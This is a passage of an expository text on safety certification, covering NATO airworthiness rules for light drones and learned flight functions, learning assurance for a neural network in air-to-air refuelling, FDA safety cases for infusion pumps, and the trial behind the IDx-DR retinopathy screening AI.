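The manufacturer starts by listing the conditions of use, including missions, weather, lighting, launch sites and how many aircraft will fly at once. This list defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the authority approves the system to work. Evidence from daylight flights over land does not support approval for night flights from a ship.

Some tests cover a wide range of conditions at once. The default design load in a manoeuvre is 3.8 times the aircraft's weight, and the main structure must hold 1.5 times that load without collapsing. For a 50 kg aircraft, that means holding the weight of 285 kg. One static test at that load covers every smaller load distributed in the same way. There is no equivalent margin for software or for a motor that might stop, so they need a different approach.

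Suppose the aircraft has a single electric motor that stops about once in 5,000 flight hours, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If every stop led to an uncontrolled crash, the motor alone would cause crashes at almost seven times the rate allowed for the whole aircraft. If the aircraft instead glided to any field that looked empty, the stop would be classed as hazardous, and the motor stops too often for that class as well. The manufacturer can use this motor only if the aircraft can nearly always reach a landing site chosen in advance, because the stop then counts as a major failure.

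Relying on a glide to a landing site requires an operating limit. The manufacturer has to measure how far the aircraft glides and give the result in the flight manual. An aircraft that travels ten metres forward for every metre it descends can cover 6 km from a height of 600 metres in still air. At 20 metres per second, the glide takes five minutes. Against a headwind of 8 metres per second, the aircraft covers only 3.6 km. The manual might therefore require operators to stay within 3 km of a landing site at that height and not to fly in winds above 8 metres per second. The emergency power supply must also last for the time the crew takes to notice the failure and for the whole glide.

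Some glides will still go wrong and end in an uncontrolled crash. This is a catastrophic failure condition, so if p is the fraction of glides that fail,

2 × 10⁻⁴ × p ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁶, so p ≤ 0.015.

The rule of three then requires 200 test glides, all successful, to support the 1.5% limit. Supporting the motor's failure rate takes 15,000 hours of running without a failure, which 20 motors on test benches could complete in about a month. These two tests replace a direct test of the combined event, which would take a million flight hours and is not feasible.

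It does so by assuming that whatever stops the motor does not also make the glide fail. If a flat battery stops the motor and cuts power to the autopilot, the glide fails every time. Even if all other glides succeeded, no more than 1.5% of motor stops could be allowed to have such a cause. The 200 test glides would not reveal the problem if the test team always switched off the motor with a full battery. Engineers have to find the shared battery by studying the wiring, as they do on an airliner.

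NATO also requires every light unmanned aircraft to have an emergency recovery capability. It can be a system that ends the flight immediately, a procedure that reduces the danger to people below, or both. It must work at every speed and height the aircraft can fly, even in the worst weather allowed, and the design must prevent anyone from triggering it by accident.

Where the aircraft flies affects the risk as much as how often it fails. Suppose an uncontrolled crash would kill everyone within an area of 50 square metres. In a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, that area contains 0.05 people on average. An aircraft at the limit would then cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour. Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, the figure is a hundred times lower. An aircraft that crashed ten times as often would still be safer over the farmland than the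 compliant one over the town.

NATO's rules let an authority give a restricted certificate to an aircraft that misses some of the requirements and confine it to sparsely populated areas. This restriction protects people only if the aircraft stays within those areas, and a navigation fault could send it over a town. NATO therefore classes flight outside the planned or contingency areas as catastrophic.

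After approval, the manufacturer must keep tracking problems that affect safety. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would reach 100,000 hours in its first year. Its operators could then check the limit for the whole aircraft against the fleet's record, but only after flying those hours over people.

### Flight that the crew cannot predict

STANAG 4671 takes a more traditional approach to larger aircraft. Its text, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), adapts the European civil rules for small aeroplanes and aims for a comparable minimum level of airworthiness. A standards catalogue still lists the April 2019 edition as current. The requirements leave out several subjects, including collision avoidance, cybersecurity and weapons release. They also exclude "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight along a path that nobody has set in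 advance, or with actions that the crew cannot predict.

NATO expects national authorities to approve the excluded subjects in other ways, and lets them add conditions. For example, *Certified Category UAS*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), accepts STANAG 4671 for fixed-wing unmanned aircraft, with additions. An automatic response to a lost radio link needs no special treatment, because it is programmed before the flight and the crew know what the aircraft will do. If the aircraft can act in ways that the remote pilot or air traffic control cannot predict, the applicant must propose design requirements for that behaviour, and DASA must approve them. These requirements need to cover only what could directly harm airworthiness.

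The manufacturer of a learned flight function may therefore have to draft some of the rules for judging it, and the authority has little experience to help it challenge them. Around 2021, DASA noted that designers and authorities had not yet used STANAG 4671 much, so even the rules for predictable aircraft lacked a proven safety record.

The exclusion depends on what the crew can predict, and not on whether the software learned its behaviour from data. A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic in the computing sense, because the same image always produces the same output. The crew may still be unable to tell what it will do next. Consider three hypothetical functions:

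- A network measures the aircraft's position relative to a runway, and the autopilot follows a fixed approach path. The crew know where the aircraft should go, so the exclusion probably does not apply.
- A network chooses a route around a storm during the flight. Nobody has set the path in advance, so the exclusion applies.
- A conventional search program chooses the route around the storm. The exclusion applies here too, although nothing in the program was learned.

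The first function still has to meet STANAG 4671's ordinary requirements, including its software levels, so avoiding the exclusion does not make the network easy to approve.

A manufacturer might argue that crews can learn to predict the route planner. One way to test this is to pause a simulator just before each decision and ask operators what the aircraft will do. Even if they were right 300 times in a row, their true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. With one such decision per flight hour, the aircraft could surprise its crew about once every 100 hours.

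A more promising argument is that the crew need to know only that the aircraft will stay inside a given corridor and above a given height, not its exact route. A separate monitor, written as ordinary software, could enforce both limits. The manufacturer would then have to justify the limits and the monitor, but could say much less about the network.

The 2014 rules for light aircraft do not explicitly exclude unpredictable flight, but their definition of "catastrophic" has a similar effect. If a learned route planner took the 50 kg aircraft outside its planned and contingency areas once in 10,000 hours, the rate of that fault alone would be more than three times the limit for the whole aircraft.

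Speakers and papers at NATO meetings in 2018 addressed the wider problem of assuring autonomous systems, but their work was not NATO guidance. Specialists who met in Lisbon that October found no generic tool for assessing the risk. At a meeting in December, the computer scientist Constance Heitmeyer sorted the problems into three groups: those engineers had already solved, those autonomous systems share with other systems, and those specific to autonomy. For the route planner, giving the monitor its own power supply would be a solved problem, writing complete requirements would be a shared one, and showing that the training data cover the approved conditions would be specific to autonomy.

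### Requirements for training data

Civil regulators have done more on that third group than military ones. In Europe the civil aviation rules do not apply to military aircraft, which each country certifies for itself. In her master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military work on certifying machine learning lagged behind civil work. Military aircraft also have functions that civil regulators never had to consider, such as evasive manoeuvres and identifying targets. She proposes a new STANAG on the subject.

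Two years later she and two colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space tried the civil approach on hypothetical military systems in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025). They used a process called learning assurance, which the European civil regulator EASA has adopted in its guidance. Developers write requirements for the learned component and its data, train the component and check the result. They then build the trained network into the aircraft's computer and check it again. An industry standard for this process was still being prepared in 2025. Its first version will focus on networks that learn from labelled examples before delivery, so it will not address networks that keep learning in service.

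One example is in-flight refuelling, where a tanker passes fuel to another aircraft, the receiver, through a rigid pipe called a boom. Airbus already has a certified system that controls the boom automatically. In the example, a neural network helps by finding the receiver in camera images and drawing a box around it.

The requirements start with the operating domain. The network must recognise two types of fighter, the F-15 and the F-16, in clear and cloudy weather, while the tanker flies over sea or desert. De Cacqueray and colleagues refine the weather requirement into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. From this they derive a requirement that each condition make up a quarter of the images in the training set and in most of the test sets. In those same sets, 30% of the images must show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and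 10% no receiver.

This restores some of the traceability that a network otherwise lacks, because a reviewer can trace "cloudy weather" to a set of images and check whether there are enough of them. The reviewer can also see that night images are missing, so nobody should use the network at night.

A dataset could meet both quotas and still contain no images of F-16s alone on a sunny afternoon, because each quota counts only one property. Four lighting conditions, two kinds of surface and four combinations of aircraft make 32 cases, not counting variations in the angle of the receiver or the shape of the clouds. The developers would need a minimum number of images for each case that matters.

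Another requirement is that each image belong to only one dataset, so that no test image is also used in training. But some of the images come from flight-test videos, in which consecutive frames are almost identical. Developers could follow the rule and still get a misleadingly high test score by putting one frame in the training set and the next in the test set. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other would prevent this.

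Existing footage does not cover the operating domain, so de Cacqueray and colleagues would add images from a simulator. The test results then depend partly on whether the simulator reproduces the glare, haze and camera faults of a real flight.

The performance requirement is a minimum average score for correct boxes. The score uses overlap, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 units square and one is 2 units too far to the right, they share 80 square units out of 120, an overlap of 0.67. The thresholds for a correct box range from 0.5 to 0.95, so this box counts as correct only at the lower ones. The score is useful for comparing networks, but it does not measure the failure rate per flight hour. A network could have a good average and still lose the receiver for ten seconds at a time, which would matter much more than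 the same number of errors scattered across many flights.

In this example the average may be good enough, because the safety assessment gives the network level D, the lowest level with any objectives. One requirement is that the network's safety effects be no worse than minor. Training data cannot ensure this, because the effects depend on what the boom controller and the human operator do with a wrong box, so the evidence has to come from the rest of the refuelling system. The example therefore does not show whether the process would be enough for a network that could cause a catastrophe, such as the route planner on the 50 kg aircraft, which would need level B unless the rest of the design reduced its responsibility.

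De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that military standards may have to add requirements for mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics. Combat would also make it harder to stay within the operating domain. A fighter short of fuel might meet the tanker at dusk over a forest, conditions in which the network is not approved for use. The crew would need a way to refuel the fighter without the network, or someone with authority would have to decide in advance whether they may use it anyway.

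## Infusion pumps and the FDA's request for a safety case

Like an airliner, a medical device usually needs a regulator's permission before it can be sold. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has no numerical limit equivalent to aviation's one failure in a billion hours, and it decides on most moderate-risk devices by comparing the new model with an older one. In 2010, after tens of thousands of reports of problems with infusion pumps, it began asking their manufacturers for a safety case as well.

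### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the least risky, such as bandages, and most of these need no review before sale. Class III covers the riskiest, such as implanted pacemakers, and the manufacturer normally has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Infusion pumps are in class II, for which manufacturers usually file a submission called a 510(k), after a section of the law. According to the glossary on the FDA's *Infusion Pump* pages, the manufacturer has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

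The manufacturer of a new pump compares it with the predicate on points such as use, accuracy and how soon each sounds an alarm when the tube is blocked. The new pump may use different technology if data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

This comparison avoids much repeated work, but it shows only that the new pump is no worse than the old one. If the old keypad sometimes registers a digit twice and nobody has noticed, a new pump with the same keypad passes the comparison. It can then serve as the predicate for the next model.

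### Risk files and software classes

The manufacturer's own risk management supports the comparison, usually under the international standard ISO 14971 (current edition 2019). The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each could be, and judges the result against its own criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it out, then add a protection such as an alarm, and only then rely on warnings in the instructions. A risk that still exceeds the criteria and can't practicably be reduced further may be acceptable if the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer continues to review the risks after the device is sold, because complaints may show that its estimates were wrong.

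Software has its own standard, IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It has three classes: C, the strictest, for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury; B, for software whose failure could cause lesser injuries; and A, for software that cannot cause unacceptable harm. Developers must assume that the software will fail when they choose its class, so they don't have to estimate how likely failure is. A protection outside the software, such as the incubator's separate cut-out, can justify a lower class. Developers must produce a detailed design for each unit of code in class C software, but not in class A software.

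Software became a concern for device regulators largely because of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the machine was set up wrongly, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this. If an operator corrected a mistyped treatment mode within about eight seconds, the program could miss the change and hit the patient directly with the powerful beam meant for making X-rays.

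Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, reported that the older Therac-20 had a similar software fault. Its interlocks had kept the fault from hurting anyone, so its good record was evidence that the interlocks worked, not that the code was safe. Comparing the two machines would have been reassuring unless someone asked why the older one's faults had caused no harm. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had left out software errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. Since 1997, FDA rules have required manufacturers to validate software as part of a device's design.

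### The reports of 2005 to 2009

The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events linked to infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, when US hospitals and other healthcare settings had over two million pumps. More than 500 of the reports concerned deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report does not prove that the pump caused the event, and hospitals do not report every event, so these figures are only a rough guide to the harm.

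Manufacturers also carried out 87 recalls in those years, 14 in class I and 70 in class II. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order to devices, so class I recalls are the most serious, involving products with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death.

The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump. Some alarms failed to sound when they should have, and some screens did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A fault called "key bounce" made one pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two, which multiplies the dose by ten. The FDA concluded that many of the failures, including some that looked like user error, came from poor design, and that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

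In April 2010 the FDA started an improvement initiative. It published draft guidance, wrote to every manufacturer, and offered to examine their code before they applied. The method was static analysis, which uses a computer to search source code for patterns that suggest an error, such as the use of a value before it has been set. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* page lists "exhaustive testing" among the traditional methods it contrasts with static analysis, although exhaustive testing is no more feasible for a pump than for an aircraft. Static analysis can search all of the code for some kinds of error, but it cannot establish whether a dose is right for a patient.

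That same month, the FDA told the manufacturer Baxter to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the US because Baxter had failed for years to correct serious faults, Medical Device Network reported.

### What the FDA asked for

The FDA issued *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* as final guidance in December 2014, and it was still final guidance in September 2026. The FDA had planned to turn the draft into binding rules, but the final version only makes recommendations. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

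The FDA asks for the usual claims, arguments and evidence, under a top claim that a particular pump is safe for particular patients in particular conditions. To support this claim, the manufacturer has to address four hazards of the whole system: drug delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shock. The FDA tabulates possible causes under eight headings, from electrical faults to user errors, and warns manufacturers to look for others.

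Three of the FDA's recommendations address weaknesses in the Nimrod's safety case. The manufacturer should make a separate argument, which the FDA calls a confidence case, that its list of hazards is complete. It should justify the criteria it used to judge each protection good enough. It should also trace every hazardous situation to at least one protection tested in the final design, so that a hazard left open, like the Nimrod's H73, would show up as a gap.

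The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the request, adds that most submissions are for modified pumps, and that manufacturers typically analyse how a change affects the part they changed. A safety case for the whole pump already shows what else depends on that part. It also gives reviewers a systematic account of how the pump differs from its predicate, and the FDA thought reviewers were likely to miss something important without one. The legal test is still equivalence, so the safety case helps with the comparison but does not replace it.

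### One branch: too much morphine

Suppose a pump delivers morphine at a concentration of 0.2 mg per millilitre. The doctor has ordered 2 mg an hour, so the nurse should enter 10 ml an hour. One claim in the safety case is that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. The causes below come from the FDA's tables, and the protections and tests are invented to fit them.

| Cause | Protection | Evidence |
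|---|---|---|
| Key bounce | The program ignores a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds | Measurements of bounce on new and worn keypads |
| Nurse presses a key twice | Upper dose limit for each drug; screen asking the nurse to confirm | Tests of the limits; trial with nurses |
| Stored rate becomes corrupted | A second processor with its own copy of the rate counts the motor's turns and stops it | Tests in which engineers alter the stored rate |
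| Pumping mechanism out of calibration | Calibration check at each service | Accuracy tests at low, medium and high flow |
| Drug runs in under its own weight | Clamp that closes when the tube leaves the pump | Tests with the bag at its greatest height |

If the nurse's zero registers twice, the rate becomes 100 ml an hour, or 20 mg of morphine. A limit of 10 mg an hour would block it. But if a small child needs 1 ml an hour and the 1 registers twice, the rate becomes 11 ml an hour, or 2.2 mg. That is 11 times the prescribed dose but still far below the limit, which was chosen for adults. A reviewer who tries a few numbers will find this gap, and the manufacturer then needs separate limits for children. It also needs evidence that hospitals will load the right limits, because the FDA lists an incorrect drug library (the file of limits) as a separate cause.

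The confirmation screen is harder to assess. If 60 nurses take part in the trial and all of them notice the wrong rate, the result is still consistent, by the rule of three, with one nurse in 20 missing it. At that miss rate, if one infusion in 1,000 has a doubled digit that gets past the limits, a hospital that gives 100,000 infusions a year could have five resulting overdoses a year. Nurses in a trial also know they are being watched, and on a busy ward they may confirm the screen out of habit.

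The limit and the screen cannot catch corruption of the stored rate that happens after the nurse has confirmed it, so the second processor needs its own copy of the rate. If a motor running at 100 ml an hour takes 30 seconds to stop, the patient receives about 0.17 mg in that time, the amount prescribed for five minutes. A 30-second delay is therefore acceptable in the safety case for this drug, but it might be too long for a stronger one.

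The clamp is the easiest part to test, because if it holds with the bag at its greatest height, it should hold at every lower height. The FDA likewise asks for accuracy tests at the limits of a pump's operating range.

The manufacturer has to explain in the confidence case why these five causes are the only ones that matter. It should search complaints, recalls and published reports about similar pumps. FDA reviewers do the same, and use reports about pumps in service to check the arguments. If reports on the previous model include overdoses that nobody could explain, the list of five causes is probably incomplete.

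The FDA also wants the safety case to cover harm caused by the protections themselves. NATO can require a missile to return to a safe state when something goes wrong, but a pump has no state that is safe for every patient. Stopping it protects somebody on morphine but may kill somebody who needs a drug to keep up their blood pressure. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 of the most serious recalls from 2001 to 2017. Of the 66 with an identifiable main harm, 36 involved too little of the drug and 18 too much. A manufacturer that works only on preventing over-infusion, and stops the pump at every doubt, could make under-infusion, the more common problem, worse.

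### What reviewers and manufacturers found

The FDA did not consider the first safety cases particularly successful, according to *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010), an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. Another Gray Sheet article, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*, reported that Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed pumps, also said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions.

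The FDA then ran a pilot with 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page reports that manufacturers took longer to answer questions, but that more pumps were cleared and fewer applicants withdrew, with no significant change in the FDA's own review time. This suggests that the safety cases helped applicants get through the process, although the FDA was also encouraging early meetings, which could have had the same effect. The results don't show that the pumps were safer.

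Estimates of the time needed to prepare a safety case varied widely. The FDA allowed 112 hours for each one. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, and another, who had surveyed manufacturers, reported an average of 12.83 person-months and a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, the average comes to about 2,050 hours, 18 times the FDA's figure. Much of the gap arose because the FDA did not count the work of finding hazards and designing protections, which its rules already required. If manufacturers had been doing that work, writing it up as an argument should have taken fairly little time. The high estimates may mean that some had not, although 112 hours also seems very little for an argument that covers dozens of hazards.

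Some engineers doubted that safety cases added anything. *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, in MedTech Spectrum, describes how its author had to write one for a pump in 2017 and at first saw no value in it beyond the design documents, risk files and test reports the team already had. Manufacturers now have more help, including a detailed hypothetical example in *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019) from AAMI, an association that writes standards for medical equipment.

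The FDA also no longer seemed to expect a clinical study for every pump, according to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014). The agency recommends one when simulated use is not enough, for instance because the pump's technology differs from that of the predicate device.

### Whether patients became safer

Nobody appears to have published a study that answers this. The available figures conflict, and none isolates the effect of safety cases.

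Gao and colleagues found that class I recalls peaked in 2013 and then declined gradually until 2017. The decline started before the final guidance came out, so it is weak evidence that the guidance reduced recalls. Hospitals also keep pumps for years, so many of those in use at the time were probably designed before the FDA asked for safety cases. The most common cause the FDA determined was still the design of the device, which accounted for 28 of the 70 recalls.

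Later recall figures look worse than those from 2005 to 2009, when there were 14 class I recalls for all external pumps. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists 90 recalls between February 2021 and March 2026 for the main category of infusion pump alone, 46 of them class I. Several of these recent recalls involve companies that repair pumps, whose work a safety case written at the design stage may not cover, and the FDA may have become stricter in how it classifies recalls. Still, the figures show no sign of the reduction in recalls that the guidance was meant to achieve.

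The number of adverse event reports is even less useful, because a surge can come from cracked cases rather than overdoses. The same category had 888,020 reports in 2022 and 53,488 in 2025. Across the whole period, more than 700,000 mention a crack, and about 695,000 record no clinical signs or symptoms in the patient.

A better study would compare serious injuries per million hours of use among pumps cleared with and without a safety case over the same years. The FDA knows which submissions contained a safety case, but someone would have to collect the hours of use from hospitals. The FDA said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results, and it must keep trade secrets in the submissions confidential. Researchers therefore cannot check whether the safety case for a recalled pump omitted the fault or listed it without an adequate answer. MedTech Dive reported on one recall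 of more than 52,000 pumps sold between 2015 and 2024, after nearly 3,700 complaints, six serious injuries and a death. The complaints included battery failures, blockages and leaks, all of which are in the FDA's tables of hazards.

### Health software in England

In England, a safety case is compulsory for much of the software that hospitals use, including systems for patient records and electronic prescribing. Manufacturers must follow the standard DCB0129, and the organisations that deploy the software must follow its companion, DCB0160. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* questions whether a more rigorous prescribed process produces a safer system, as critics of DO-178C also do.

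Under DCB0129, the manufacturer keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves the report. The hospital receives it and writes its own, covering how it will use the software. For a prescribing system, the manufacturer might show that the screen always displays the unit beside the dose, and the hospital would have to check that its own drug list has the right units.

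This division would also suit the morphine pump, where the manufacturer programs the limit but the hospital may choose its value. The FDA's guidance addresses only manufacturers, but its reviewers examine a pump's safety case before the pump goes on sale. The English standards rely mainly on the manufacturer's and the hospital's own clinicians. Those clinicians know the wards better than a regulator does, but they work for organisations that want the software in use.

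### Benefit in place of a fixed limit

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is the same however useful the flight is. The FDA has no such limit for pumps, and a manufacturer's argument may be qualitative. The accuracy a pump needs also depends on the drug. A 10% error hardly matters for saline, but it could be dangerous for a drug whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

This is partly because refusing a device can also hurt patients. Without a pump, a nurse has to set the flow by hand. If that leads to a serious overdose in one infusion in 10,000 and a pump reduces it to one in 100,000, rejecting the pump for missing a target of one in a million would cause nine extra overdoses per 100,000 infusions. Industry speakers made a similar point at a 2010 FDA workshop, warning that stricter requirements might reduce recalls but delay safer designs, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA,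 Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*.

A fixed limit might not have forced the improvements that pumps needed, either. The 500 deaths reported in five years come to about 100 a year. If two million pumps each ran for 2,000 hours a year, that would be one death in 40 million hours, a lower rate than the one severe accident in 10 million hours that the British authority allowed for all of Concorde's systems together. The comparison is crude, since an airliner accident can kill hundreds of people and many deaths involving pumps go unreported. But the FDA had good reason to act whatever the rate, because manufacturers could have prevented many of the failures at reasonable cost.

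The disadvantage is that manufacturers choose their own criteria. A manufacturer whose pump overdoses a patient once in 50,000 infusions can decide that once in 40,000 is acceptable. The FDA's main defence is to make the manufacturer justify the figure in the safety case, which works only if the reviewer is prepared to reject a poor justification.

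## The approval of an autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

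Unlike most makers of infusion pumps, IDx, the Iowa company that developed the program, had no older device to compare it with. Much of the program's behaviour also came from training data rather than written requirements, so the main evidence for approval was a trial with 900 patients.

### From photographs to a referral

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. Patients with diabetes should have regular eye examinations, but fewer than half do. IDx-DR moves the first check to the primary care clinic, which many patients already visit.

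An operator at the clinic takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The clinic's computer sends them to the company's server, where one algorithm checks whether the images are sharp and well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If they don't pass, the operator retakes them, first widening the patient's pupils with eye drops if necessary.

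A second algorithm then checks for disease, using separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

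Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* gives the two possible results. If the program detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. After a negative result, the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs are still too poor for a result, the clinic has to test again or refer the patient.

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that separate detectors make the program more robust to small changes in an image. They also expect less ethnic bias, because the signs of retinopathy are the same in everyone. The design lets developers test each detector separately, which they could not do with one large network. But they still have to check each detector against labelled examples, as with any learned component.

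### A new type of device

A new kind of device with no predicate normally falls into class III, the riskiest class. The manufacturer can instead file a De Novo request, which the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page describes as a route for novel devices whose risks the FDA can manage with less demanding controls. For class II devices, these controls include special controls, which are rules written for that type of device. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device that presents a potential unreasonable risk of injury goes into class III if the FDA doesn't know enough to write adequate special controls.

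IDx filed its request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it three months later. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by a consultancy in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists three risks and what manufacturers must do about each:

| Risk | Required measures |
|---|---|
| The device misses disease, which delays treatment | Clinical testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; a protocol for later changes; warnings in the labelling |
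| The device reports disease that isn't there, which leads to unnecessary procedures | The same, without the labelling |
| The operator cannot supply good enough photographs | Labelling, training, and tests of whether the training works |

The submission included the usual software documents, such as a hazard analysis, requirements and tests of each unit. These are good evidence that the program sends the right photographs to the server and returns the result to the right patient. They can't show how often the learned detectors miss a diseased eye, so that had to be measured in clinical testing.

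Later manufacturers can use IDx-DR as a predicate, but the special controls still require clinical performance data for any device of this type, a requirement that many other kinds of AI device do not face. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that one competitor, AEYE Health, tested its product in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

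### The trial

IDx paid for the trial, which ran from January to July 2017 in ten primary care practices across the United States. The FDA gave input on the endpoints and statistics. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and withheld the results and images from the company until the trial ended. These precautions matter for a learned program because a developer with access could have retrained it on the test patients' data.

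The participants were adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision and people who had had laser treatment on the retina. Partway through, recruiters began to look for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, as the protocol allowed, so that enough participants would have retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

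The trial's reference standard for retinopathy was a much more thorough examination. At the same visit, a certified photographer took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images, and a scan measuring retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing the program's result, and the majority grade was used.

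Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures. The readers could not provide a complete grading for 40 of them, and the program gave no result for another 33, which left 819 for the analysis. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not. A statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the targeted recruitment, gave slightly different percentages from these counts:

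| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of other patients with a negative result) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the program's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets, but the statistical test was less strict than those targets. It required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which the results did comfortably. The results do not rule out a true sensitivity slightly below the 85% target, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%.

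Because 40 patients had no grading, the true result could have been worse than the one reported. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the program was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which still passes the 75% test.

An almost identical version of the program had detected 97% of diseased patients in a laboratory dataset. The drop of ten percentage points was likely due to several differences in the trial: novices took the photographs, the patients were less selected, and the reference examination could reveal disease outside the program's field of view. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same images that the program saw, so neither was marked wrong for missing disease that the images didn't show. A test on stored images can therefore overstate a program's accuracy even when none of those images were used to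 train it.

### What 819 patients can show

The trial gives a good estimate of average performance among patients like its participants, photographed with the same camera by similarly trained staff. The estimate becomes much less precise for smaller groups. If a program detects a share p of n diseased patients, the 95% interval extends roughly this far on either side:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.87, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for all 198 diseased patients and about 15 points for 20. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, but an exact calculation gives a similar result. If the program detects 17 out of 20, or 85%, the interval runs from 62% to 97%.

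If the program's true sensitivity in this group were only 70%, it would still detect at least 17 of the 20 cases about one time in nine. A manufacturer could then conclude that the program works as well for this group as for everyone else, when it misses cases at more than twice the rate.

A subgroup of about this size in the trial was the 19 participants whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. The program detected 16 of them, or 84%, with a confidence interval from 60% to 97%.

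Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex or race on sensitivity, but for some groups this is very weak evidence that sensitivity is the same. Only 12 of the 819 participants in the analysis were Asian, and about three of them would have had retinopathy if it was as common among them as among the others. Estimating one group's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires about 174 patients with the disease, or roughly 720 participants at the trial's rate of disease.

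Rare cases may not appear in a trial. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual scar that causes the detectors to make errors, a sample of 819 has a 44% chance of including no such patient. Even one or two would not reveal much. The IDx-DR trial had 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form in which new blood vessels grow, and the program detected them all. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost one in five.

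The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is, even if the program performs equally well. Among the trial's participants, it was 73%. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the program would detect 87 of them and wrongly refer 84 others, so about half of its positive results would be correct.

The FDA restricted the approval to match the evidence. IDx-DR may be used only for adults who have diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with images from the Topcon NW400, the camera used in the trial. The program does not check for other eye diseases, as its labelling warns, so a negative result does not mean that a patient's eyes are healthy. In the trial, six of the 11 participants whose optic discs had a feature associated with glaucoma received negative results.

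### Why 87% was enough

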